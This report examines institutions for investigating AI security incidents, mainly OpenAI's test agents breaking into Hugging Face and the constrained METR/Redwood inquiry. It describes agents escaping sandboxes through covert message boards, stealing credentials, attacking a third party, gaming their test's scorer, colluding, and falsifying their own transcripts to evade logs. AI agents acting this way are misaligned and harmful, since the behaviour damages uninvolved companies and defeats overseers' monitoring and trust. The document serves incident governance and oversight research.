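# Institutions for Handling AI Security Incidents

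## What AI security incidents are and what an institution must do about them

An AI security incident is an event in which an AI system, acting on its own or misused by someone, gains unauthorized access to computer systems or damages them. The cases behind the current debate involve agents, which are AI models that use tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out a task over many steps. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call it the first publicly verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved company's systems on their own from start to finish. No established body had the job of finding out what happened. How to design such a body, and whether anyone could trust it, depends on what counts as an incident and how much work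 each one creates.

### Three kinds of incident

An agent can act against its developer's intent, as OpenAI's agents did. A person can also misuse a model that follows instructions. Kurt Gaudette, of the industrial cybersecurity firm Dragos, described such a case at a US Senate hearing on 30 September 2026. According to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), an AI system steered an attacker towards the network that runs the machinery of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Finally, an outsider can attack the AI system itself. In 2025 the security team Aim Labs showed that an email containing malicious instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal a user's sensitive information without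 the user knowing.

Agents that overstep are the main subject here because they put investigators in the most awkward position. The developer holds most of the evidence, and its own training, testing and supervision are in question. After misuse, investigators can look for a culprit, which police forces and security firms know how to do. After an attack on an AI system, the developer is a victim and has good reason to help.

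The terms "safety" and "security" cause some confusion. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) use "safety" for protecting the outside world from AI systems and "security" for protecting AI systems from the outside world. By these definitions, OpenAI had a safety incident in July, although for Hugging Face it was plainly a security breach. Wei and Heim exclude attacks on AI systems from their study but concede that the categories overlap in practice. For example, someone might cause property damage by talking a model out of its safeguards.

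It can take an investigation just to decide which kind of incident has happened. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Mitchell, a critic, objects to the phrase "going rogue" when people built the agents to find software exploits and then placed them in flawed or permissive environments: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI models, points out in the same article that agents repeatedly chose routes their operators had not authorised. Both could be right about the same event. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cautions that a bad action does not prove misalignment (roughly, that the model has aims its developer did not intend), because the model may have had a benign reason. It adds that researchers who investigated alarming behaviour have mostly found benign explanations.

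Definitions also differ on whether an incident must cause harm. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that most policy definitions require actual harm, including that of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The editors of the AI Incident Database, a public collection, also accept near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. The Monterrey attack was a near miss. If other fields are any guide, an institution that ignored near misses would lose most of the incidents it could study. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

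There is no settled way to count AI security incidents. Sidhu and colleagues list as open problems when a single incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. For example, about 700 agents took part in compromising Hugging Face, and someone keeping a register could record that as one incident or 700.

### METR's 44 incidents

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, investigated how common such behaviour is. Its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 describes 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information and their most capable internal models to examine, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

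METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers 44 incidents. METR's staff found 18 in their own capability tests. They had more than 100 solutions they judged to be cheating, and kept the ones that looked most interesting on a quick review. Another 24 came from public documents that METR had an AI agent search. Of these, 21 were in Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, and 3 were in an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared the remaining 2 anonymously.

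This list can't be used to calculate how often incidents occur. Nearly half of it comes from Anthropic's system cards, which probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes more than how its models behave. The list also includes incidents other than break-ins, such as an agent fabricating results for its user. METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch. Senator Andy Kim raised the same worry at the September hearing.

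The list shows that the behaviour recurs across several developers' models, both in tests and in what METR believes is mostly real use. In 25 of the incidents the agent combined overreach with deception, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs, so METR judged that routine monitoring could have caught every incident. But by September Chris Painter, METR's president, was telling senators that OpenAI's agents had spent days trying to conceal their cheating, and that they had tried to interfere with logs, as Liu reported.

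### The jobs, in order

Someone has to receive reports, preserve the evidence, contain the harm, warn others at risk, investigate causes, publish the findings, and check that the developer makes the fixes. These jobs overlap and follow only roughly this order, and they can be split among several bodies.

Incident reports have to come from other sources as well as a company's own automated monitors. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that whoever reports an incident first submit what they can reasonably provide, marking each entry as known, estimated or unknown, and file fuller reports later. Many incidents go unreported because people fear the consequences. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report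 an incident if the law protected the report from legal discovery.

Preserving evidence means, above all, keeping transcripts, the stored records of what an agent reasoned, did and received in each run. Investigators also need to know which version of the model ran, what permissions it had and who changed them. Sidhu and colleagues would also keep records of the organisation's safeguards, risk assumptions and approvals, because the failure may lie there. They doubt that the memory systems of current agents record enough to reconstruct an incident, especially where many agents work together. Wei and Heim also note that firms that fear litigation may deliberately keep less documentation.

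Containment means pausing the model, closing the route it took and cancelling stolen credentials, which requires knowing whose model it is. The Decoder reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models had carried out the hack, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI later said that its agents had compromised credentials on four other platforms, whose owners also needed a warning. The delay was foreseeable. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, had rehearsed a loss of control at an AI company in April and June 2025. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that monitoring and response in that exercise lagged well behind what the models could do.

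Investigating causes is the largest job. In a post dated 28 July 2026 in METR's *Updates*, METR's researchers set out what outsiders should try to answer. According to The Decoder's summary, they would begin with the scope of the misbehaviour: which models took part, which safeguards were running, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it deceived people or colluded with other copies, and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the root cause, the condition in training, design or organisation without which the incident would not have happened. This includes asking whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would remove the cause.

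To explain the behaviour, investigators would have to run the models themselves and reproduce it in similar situations. They would read complete transcripts, interview staff and use automated classifiers to search the training data for similar episodes. The most thorough method is ablation, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, though a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

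Checking a fix is harder for AI than for ordinary software. A programmer can patch a security hole, but Wei and Heim observe that AI safety failures are probabilistic and harder to correct in the model itself. A retrained model may behave well only because it hasn't yet encountered the conditions that trigger the failure. Whoever checks the fix therefore has to test the model many times in situations similar to the original one. A company's announcement that it has dealt with the problem is no substitute for this testing.

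### Who diagnoses and who decides

One proposal for the first 72 hours after an incident, a draft offered for criticism, assigns the diagnosis and the decisions to different people. The company has the fastest access to the evidence in the first hours, but it also has strong commercial and reputational reasons to settle quickly on a story. Its staff should therefore secure the logs, record the model versions and write down what they observed separately from what they think it means. They should seriously consider mundane explanations, such as the model repeating something from its training data, the exploit working only in the test environment, or the logging having broken. Their preliminary report would rank the rival explanations, give a confidence level for its conclusions and record any disagreement among the staff. An independent technical evaluator would then have enough access to challenge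 the report.

Meanwhile, somebody must decide whether the company should shut off the model, warn its competitors, give the maintainers of vulnerable software the details of the exploit, or contact a foreign government. Experts can estimate the consequences of each option, but the choice also involves legal authority, economic cost, civil liberties and national security, and technical skill doesn't give anyone a mandate to decide which consequences the public should accept. The proposal therefore leaves the decision to accountable officials and calls for a record of who decided, on what basis and when.

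Experience in older industries gives a different reason for the split. Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine of them, from nuclear power to pesticides, and found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because people do not speak openly to an agency that may fine them for what they say. Regulators may also prefer not to hear about incidents that reflect badly on them.

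The drawback is that a body that only diagnoses depends on others to act. The 72-hour proposal partly addresses this by letting the evaluator recommend safeguards, or refer the matter to an authority that can order them, before the analysis is complete. This works for containment, but less well for deciding when to switch the model back on. Three days may be enough to justify a pause, but METR estimates that finding the cause would take far longer.

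### What trust requires

An investigator needs competence, independence, access and answerability, and these get in each other's way.

Competent investigators must be able to experiment on a model as well as read its transcripts carefully, because people may not fully understand the transcripts. According to Liu, Hobbhahn told the senators that researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in text that was not entirely English and that people could not fully understand. Experimenting on a model takes scarce skills and the developer's cooperation.

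An investigation is less independent if the developer sets its terms. After OpenAI limited the scope of the outside inquiry into its July incident, Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer restricted a crash investigation in this way. Fortune (2026) used the comparison to argue for a regulator that could make AI companies hand over evidence. Arnold and Llerena, two other critics quoted by Common Dreams, complained that the only people known to have examined the incident did so "at OpenAI’s discretion and with its consent."

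Yet the people with the best access tend to be those the company has invited in. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, because tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents that arose much earlier in development. The case for access is persuasive, but a company can withdraw its invitation. Legal power to compel documents, data or testimony would remove that dependence on the company's consent, and would make it more urgent to settle who supervises the investigator.

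An institution can start to make itself answerable by disclosing who could edit its reports. When METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in October 2026, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed this at the top and reported that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the reviewers' conclusions had not changed. Readers learn who had control over the text, but they still have to take the reviewers' word for what happened. Nor would such a disclosure alert them to a veto, because it would be blocked along with the review.

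There are sometimes good reasons to withhold details of an incident. A published exploit can help the next attacker, and transcripts may contain users' private data, which Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes recover even after anonymisation. Trade secrets are a bigger obstacle for AI than one might expect, because the root cause may lie in the training data and methods that developers are most reluctant to share. The 72-hour proposal would give each group the information its role requires. The public would learn that an investigation is under way, who is running it, whether the company has paused the model and when to expect more. Evaluators and officials would get a much fuller picture, but only people who need the exploit to repair something would receive it. Anyone withholding information would have to name a specific risk, and the decision would be reviewed later. Without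 that review, companies could cite security to hide anything they found embarrassing.

### Eight questions for every case

The same eight questions apply to each institution below. Most of the questions adapt Wei and Heim's seven design dimensions for incident reporting systems.

| Question | What the answer covers | Dimension in Wei and Heim |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it? | Company, nonprofit, industry body, regulator or other public agency | Actors submitting and receiving reports |
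| Who pays? | Source of the money, and who can cut it off | None |
| What triggers it? | Kind of event, and whether near misses count | Type of incident; level of risk materialisation |
| What can it compel? | Reports, documents, data, testimony, access to models | Enforcement of reporting |
| Who sees the evidence? | Investigators, officials, rival firms, and whether they learn who reported | Anonymity of reporters, in part |
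| What is published? | Findings, redactions, and who controls them | Post-reporting actions |
| Who checks it? | Courts, legislators, outside reviewers, or nobody | None |
| What follows? | Recommendations, audits, fines, or proof that the fixes work | Policy goal; post-reporting actions |

Wei and Heim don't address the questions about money and oversight because they were designing systems to collect reports. An institution that investigates incidents costs more than one that only collects reports, and its mistakes can do more damage. The question about triggers is already pressing in the United States. *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response* (Whitford, 2026) identified serious incidents in testing and training that pose no imminent catastrophic risk as a problem lawmakers had yet to solve.

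The answers also constrain one another. If reporting an incident can lead to a fine, few companies will do it voluntarily, and the institution will need the power to compel reports. Without that power, it will probably have to promise confidentiality to get any evidence, and the public will see less of what it finds.

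## The outside investigation of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate the July 2026 break-in while its own staff were still working out what had happened. The researchers had no legal powers, so their inquiry is a good test of how much investigators can learn when they need the company's consent for everything.

### From the first message to the public announcement

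OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, computing environments that are supposed to keep them apart from one another and off the open internet. The agents could install software through a package server inside OpenAI's network. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent in training left a note on this server on 12 May, asking other agents to upload a file it could not find. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the server into an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and also saw some of the forbidden internet access.

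The next warnings came from ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security holes. On 26 June, agents taking the test gained administrator rights over the package server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' traffic knocked the server out. Responders then discovered how much control the agents had, took the server offline and rebuilt it with some of the holes closed. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered.

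Early on 8 July agents got back on the internet through a different flaw, and later that day they set up a new message board. On 10 July one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the others. The next day agents uploaded malicious datasets that made Hugging Face's servers run their commands. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, collected credentials for its other systems and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder.

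Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to the report of the outside inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an outside party had got into its systems, according to a letter from Rep. Casar's office to OpenAI. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

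OpenAI found out what its agents had done only because they attacked OpenAI as well. On 19 July a monitoring tool detected unusual activity on the company's own network, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs that day. The responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in its own clean-up, and its investigators had found the name of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI then concluded that its models were probably responsible. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

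OpenAI connected its agents with the attack nine days after they ran their first command on Hugging Face's servers, and about eight weeks after one of its teams saw an agent on the message board. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. Fortune (2026) pointed out in July that the public knows about the incident because the two companies chose to disclose it. Platformer later added that nobody had required OpenAI to publish so much detail.

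### The terms of the inquiry

METR published its proposal for outside investigations on 28 July and reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day. Two METR staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

| Question | The METR and Redwood inquiry |
|---|---|
| Who runs it? | Two METR employees and a Redwood employee on contract to METR |
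| Who pays? | METR, which took no fee but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI |
| What triggers it? | An invitation from OpenAI |
| What can it compel? | Nothing |
| Who sees the evidence? | The three researchers, on OpenAI's premises |
| What is published? | A 91-page report, after redactions by OpenAI |
| Who checks it? | Nobody, though OpenAI repeated one of the analyses |
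| What follows? | Nothing binding |

The original plan was for two days on site at the end of July, but the total grew to six. OpenAI invited the researchers back on 5 and 6 August and again on 15 and 16 August, after they had raised doubts about how complete their data was.

The agreement listed seven questions. Six resembled questions in METR's own proposal: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the nature of ExploitGym had contributed to the misbehaviour. This was a reasonable question, but also the one most likely to shift blame from the model to the test. The answer was largely yes. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way, and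 an agent given an impossible task tends to look for ways to cheat.

OpenAI set the start date at 26 June, when it said a model first gained administrator access to the package server, and the end date at 13 July, when it said the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place. The transcripts the researchers read supported the end date. The researchers did not have permission to check the start date, and nearly all the transcripts they read came from 7 July or later.

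Under these terms, the researchers could not investigate the message boards that agents had used in training since May, or the agents' attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. They could not assess whether the agents had used the same message board to attack other companies, how far the security breach went, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how competently the company had investigated itself, or how good its planned fixes were. They also had to leave out three questions from METR's proposal: whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

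As a result, the facts that reflect worst on OpenAI's management come from OpenAI alone. It disclosed that staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June and that cyber tests resumed two days after responders found the compromised server. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing this, but the outside researchers could not ask who had made those decisions or what those people knew at the time. OpenAI also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but it describes CrowdStrike as one of the experts retained to assist OpenAI's lawyers, so the firm was hardly independent.

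The computing credits look like a smaller problem than the risk of METR losing access. The researchers used the credits to analyse OpenAI's data with OpenAI's models, and METR's standing policy allows it to accept credits but not payment.

### Who controlled the text

OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the inquiry, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public. It also gave feedback that led Wijk and colleagues to change the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. The two organisations exchanged drafts of METR's report from 1 to 24 August, and both published on 26 August. The researchers did not see OpenAI's own report in advance.

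The researchers tried to agree with OpenAI on wording to mark each redaction where it occurred. A statement on the first page lets readers know whether OpenAI removed anything important that the two sides could not agree on how to describe, without revealing what it was. In this report, the statement is that, apart from what the report notes, OpenAI redacted "no additional information that was important to our conclusions."

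The statement covers only information that mattered to the researchers' conclusions, which concern seven questions. OpenAI could therefore remove a fact about its safeguards or training methods without making the statement false.

Most of the marked redactions protect intellectual property. The researchers' private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 quotations, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also withheld details of how much work each agent could do before its run ended and how often the agents' computing environments reset. The most serious redaction concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model, because that is where one would look for a root cause.

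In a footnote, the researchers also admit they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and that this "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process." They still stand by their substantive claims. Few investigators would have volunteered this, and it makes the rest of the report more credible. But the footnote doesn't identify the judgment calls, so outsiders can't tell how the report would have differed if METR had not needed OpenAI's goodwill.

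### What the researchers found

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, including the roughly 700 that attacked Hugging Face, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. One agent coordinated others by sending out hundreds of assignments, and agents acting as recruiters persuaded others that were nearly out of budget to run experiments that would ruin their own chances of passing.

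The researchers' most useful conclusion is that the hundreds of agents that broke into Hugging Face did so mainly to find out how their test was scored. Fortune reported in July that the models had decided to steal the answers, but the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the "flag", the piece of data that proves a successful hack. They assumed, however, that the scoring system would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag improperly. As the researchers understand it, OpenAI had never implemented such a check.

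This changes what a developer should fix. If the agents had been trying to get answers, the obvious remedy would be to hide the answers better. But agents trying to understand their grader could cause trouble in any machine-scored test. OpenAI's own report, published the same day, describes the agents' actions more charitably, as a by-product of models "attempting to solve" the evaluations.

The researchers also searched the transcripts for agents that had tried to warn a person. They found none, though between three and six had considered it. The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back from particular steps, but their doubts rarely stopped them. They frequently reasoned about getting past automated checks, but only rarely about deceiving people.

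### Missing and altered records

On their first visit, the researchers worked from about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and then received about 200 more. On the second visit, they tested how complete this collection was. They took 15 messages about the attack and looked for the agents that had written them, but found only three. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI ran a larger version of the test and estimated that the collection held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

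The researchers had asked for broader data on 3 August. OpenAI at first preferred to use the existing set, because assembling the rest would take substantial extra time. For the third visit, it supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts found with a simple search for the message board's address. This time the researchers traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and probably identified the agent behind six more. They estimate that their final set of about 1,300 transcripts captured a bit over 90% of the activity on the message board between 7 and 13 July.

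OpenAI was right to allow the extra visits, though it could have refused them. If it had kept to the original two days, the report would have been based on less than a third of the evidence. It would also have missed the researchers' discovery, on the third visit, that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts.

Agents falsified transcripts by replacing part of the system that carries out their commands, so that the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. The researchers found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. Every case they found was a small and obvious test. They can't rule out that they missed more skilful forgeries, but they argue that agents capable of erasing all trace of their actions would probably have left some half-successful attempts behind. In May METR had found no incident in which an agent effectively erased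 evidence from its logs. By October it was arguing that developers should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical security infrastructure.

The copy of the message board may also be unreliable. OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents had regained administrator control of the server that held the board, so the agents could have edited or deleted messages first. The researchers think this is unlikely, since the agents had little reason to do it. They couldn't check whether the messages had been changed, because the transcripts from 19 July were outside the investigation's scope.

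The researchers also had no access to the model responsible for about 95% of the agents in the attack, an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was sensible containment, but it meant that nobody could rerun the model to see what triggered the behaviour. OpenAI kept the model in restricted storage, so a later inquiry could in principle study it under tight controls. At present, OpenAI would decide whether the knowledge was worth the risk.

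### Analysis by a model that took part

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, which is enough to fill dozens of books. Three people could not read 1,300 of them, so they delegated most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. The agents searched the transcripts, classified what they found and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack.

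Wijk and colleagues report that their analysis agents sometimes made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the researchers took some time to notice. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were studying. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding label, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first analysis agent had exaggerated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

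A worse possibility is that GPT-5.6 Sol deliberately misled the investigators. They noticed no specific lie but are not confident they would have caught one. They point out that the model had already cooperated with other agents in activity it knew to be unwanted, and that reading the transcripts might have made collusion more likely.

The researchers worry that the model's summaries made the agents look more innocent than they were and their teamwork more impressive than it was. The overall counts and the sequence of events seem fairly reliable, since the researchers tested whether the data was complete and OpenAI holds the same records. The breakdown of motives is less reliable because it comes from an analysis agent's reading of 100 transcripts, and the researchers did not have time to check its classifications closely. It classified about 60 agents as mainly trying to understand the scoring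 system and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' records.

The investigators judge that a competent human with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the job would have been infeasible without AI in the time they had. Repeating the important searches with another developer's model would partly address the problem. However, OpenAI would be unlikely to let a competitor's system read its transcripts unless someone with authority over both companies set the rules.

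The next investigation may be harder, because this one depended on agents that wrote out their reasoning in a form people could mostly follow. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote in a letter that OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as "less monitorable" when it launched the model on 3 September. He added that safety researchers, including some OpenAI had relied on for the Hugging Face inquiry, had warned that technical changes in Astra could make the same kind of investigation more difficult.

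### The critics and the replies

Peter Wildeford's complaint about the limited scope became the standard criticism of the inquiry. Senator Blumenthal raised it in a letter to OpenAI on 9 September. Citing The New York Times, he charged that OpenAI had dictated the terms, provided data from a single week and limited other access. He asked whether OpenAI had denied METR and Redwood anything they requested, and why it had restricted the period the data covered.

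The letter's charge is mostly right. The agreed period was 18 days, but the transcripts covered about a week. "Dictated" is about right for the dates but too strong for the questions, most of which followed METR's proposal. The letter is less reliable on the agents' motives. It cites METR's report for the claim that agents planned to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys to avoid detection, but the report describes agents giving up their own tasks to run experiments on the scoring system.

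Blumenthal's strongest evidence came from people who had no access to OpenAI. After METR published, other researchers found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written over several weeks by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. They suggested that OpenAI had known about the site by June and cut off access to it. METR's team had seen signs of agents communicating through other channels, and estimated that these carried only a small share of the messages about the Hugging Face attack. That may well be true of the attack, but a team free to choose its own questions could also have asked how many such sites there were.

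Rep. Casar's office asked OpenAI for the logs. OpenAI replied on 31 August by pointing to a conference talk, a blog post, technical reports and the work of METR and Redwood. Its researchers had given the talk on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference, the AI Safety Newsletter reported. OpenAI could therefore cite a narrow inquiry in reply to broad questions, including ones that METR had no permission to ask. Casar called the reply insufficient because the logs were still missing. Sen. Josh Hawley opened a probe after OpenAI released its own report, and he complained that the company had "redacted many important details", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He sent Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, 16 questions with a deadline of 1 October, TechSpot reported.

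METR answers such criticism in its report, where Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI was forthcoming, gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, let them question nine of its researchers in some depth and raised their computing limits tenfold. They call the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI gave reasons for the dates and published its own account of the earlier and later events that METR could not examine.

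Both replies are fair but limited. OpenAI seems to have been generous within the scope it had agreed to, and a hostile company could have offered far less, but Blumenthal and the other critics were mainly objecting to the scope itself. OpenAI's own account of May and July, however detailed, is still not independent, even though outsiders checked the week in between.

A lawsuit could also produce evidence. On 29 September the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California, seeking an order barring its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", according to Liu. If the case goes ahead, the group may be able to demand documents that METR could only request. But the court would examine whether OpenAI broke the law, which is a narrower question than why the agents behaved as they did.

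### The fuller inquiry that METR had proposed

Compared with METR's July proposal, the August report is a good example of the narrower, quicker kind of investigation. It came out 36 days after OpenAI's announcement and describes its answers as preliminary.

The researchers got only some of the access that METR wanted for a full investigation. They got interviews and, eventually, nearly complete transcripts, but they could not run the main model. They did not work on the training data because training was out of scope.

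OpenAI has published some clues about the cause. It says it trained the main model for persistence and for collaboration with other agents while the unintended message board and internet access were available. An obvious hypothesis is that some agents earned higher scores by using the message board, and that training then reinforced the habit. One OpenAI researcher also told METR's team that agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from one another. Testing either idea would require examining the training runs. Until an outsider does so, the public has only a plausible explanation from the company that trained the model, and can't know whether OpenAI's promised changes to its training address the real cause.

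Chris Painter, METR's president, presented the findings to the Senate on 30 September. His written evidence, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), called it critical that policymakers have reliable, factual information about what people have observed from AI systems. Liu reported that Painter told the hearing the Hugging Face attack was "just an offshoot" of a more ambitious project by the agents. Liu quotes a figure of about 10,000 agents launched in the test, whereas the August report gives tens of thousands; the other numbers match. Altman had declined an invitation to testify, so the senators heard about the incident from Painter, whose organisation had agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response.

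### The agreement with Anthropic

METR's next arrangement gave it more direct access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working in its offices with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) likens this to an employee's access. At OpenAI, the researchers could not retrieve data from the company's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset, which made them less likely to find problems that nobody thought to mention.

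Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, also cautioned that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. The August inquiry did poorly on repeatability. The researchers could not rerun some of their early experiments on the full data, and outsiders can't rerun any of them because OpenAI has not released the transcripts.

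The new access does not yet appear to have produced an investigation of an incident. METR lists two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, dated 20 October and 5 November, but they assess the company's claims about risk in general. The list omits the Hugging Face report, so METR may have published an investigation elsewhere.

### How much a small nonprofit can carry

In August METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, partly to investigate AI incidents. That is a lot for a nonprofit, and it makes it easier for METR to keep refusing fees from developers.

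People seem to be scarcer. METR sent two employees to investigate one of the most complex computer break-ins on record and borrowed a third person from Redwood. Wijk and colleagues repeatedly mention that they ran out of time. They ran 12 automated searches across all the transcripts, on subjects such as how agents organised themselves into teams and how they evaded security checks, but for several searches they had no time to read and use much of the output. Late in the work they found that some agents had persuaded another to end its run early for an experiment on the scoring system, but they never learned the result. METR's other commitments need the same kind of expert. One of its employees spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring with a colleague from Redwood, and six more are at Anthropic.

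METR also evaluates the models that it may later have to investigate. On 26 June it published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack. There is no sign that this influenced the inquiry, which attributed the attack mostly to the other model. Still, an investigator that had missed a warning sign in its own evaluation would have a reason to play it down, and such overlaps will be hard to avoid with so few qualified evaluators.

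METR's own security is another concern. On 31 August METR disclosed two incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models, and someone later systematically probed METR's internet-facing infrastructure. METR believes nobody reached sensitive information in either case. Neither incident was a disaster, but an organisation that investigates break-ins will handle working exploits, stolen credentials and developers' trade secrets, which makes it an attractive target for criminals, foreign governments and conceivably the agents under investigation.

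Working on OpenAI's premises reduced that risk, since the transcripts stayed with OpenAI. It also meant that the researchers left without some of the examples they wanted to cite, and that they couldn't confirm the ending of one anecdote they added off site. To keep a copy of the evidence, an outside investigator would need security good enough for OpenAI to trust it with the transcripts, or the legal power to take them without OpenAI's consent.

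## Aviation accident boards and confidential reporting

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents in the United States, along with major rail, road, marine and pipeline accidents. It can take evidence from a company without the company's consent, and it is the usual model for people who want a public investigator of AI incidents. The less famous Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) lets pilots and other aviation workers report their own mistakes to NASA. It collects reports of slips and near misses that hurt nobody, which are much more common than the accidents the NTSB studies in depth.

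### Separating the investigator from the regulator

The NTSB began work in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also contains the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency that certifies aircraft and enforces aviation rules. This was awkward because honest investigators might conclude that the FAA had approved a bad design or ignored a warning.

In June 1972 a cargo door blew off an American Airlines DC-10 airliner over Windsor, Ontario, and the crew managed to land. The NTSB recommended changes to the door. The FAA could have ordered them, but it accepted the manufacturer's informal promise of improvements. In March 1974 the same kind of door blew off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

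Congress made the NTSB a separate agency in the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, which took effect the following year. Its stated reason was that no agency could investigate accidents properly unless it was totally independent of the rest of the government. The board became free to criticise the FAA in public, but it could not order safety changes such as a redesigned cargo door, a power that stayed with the FAA.

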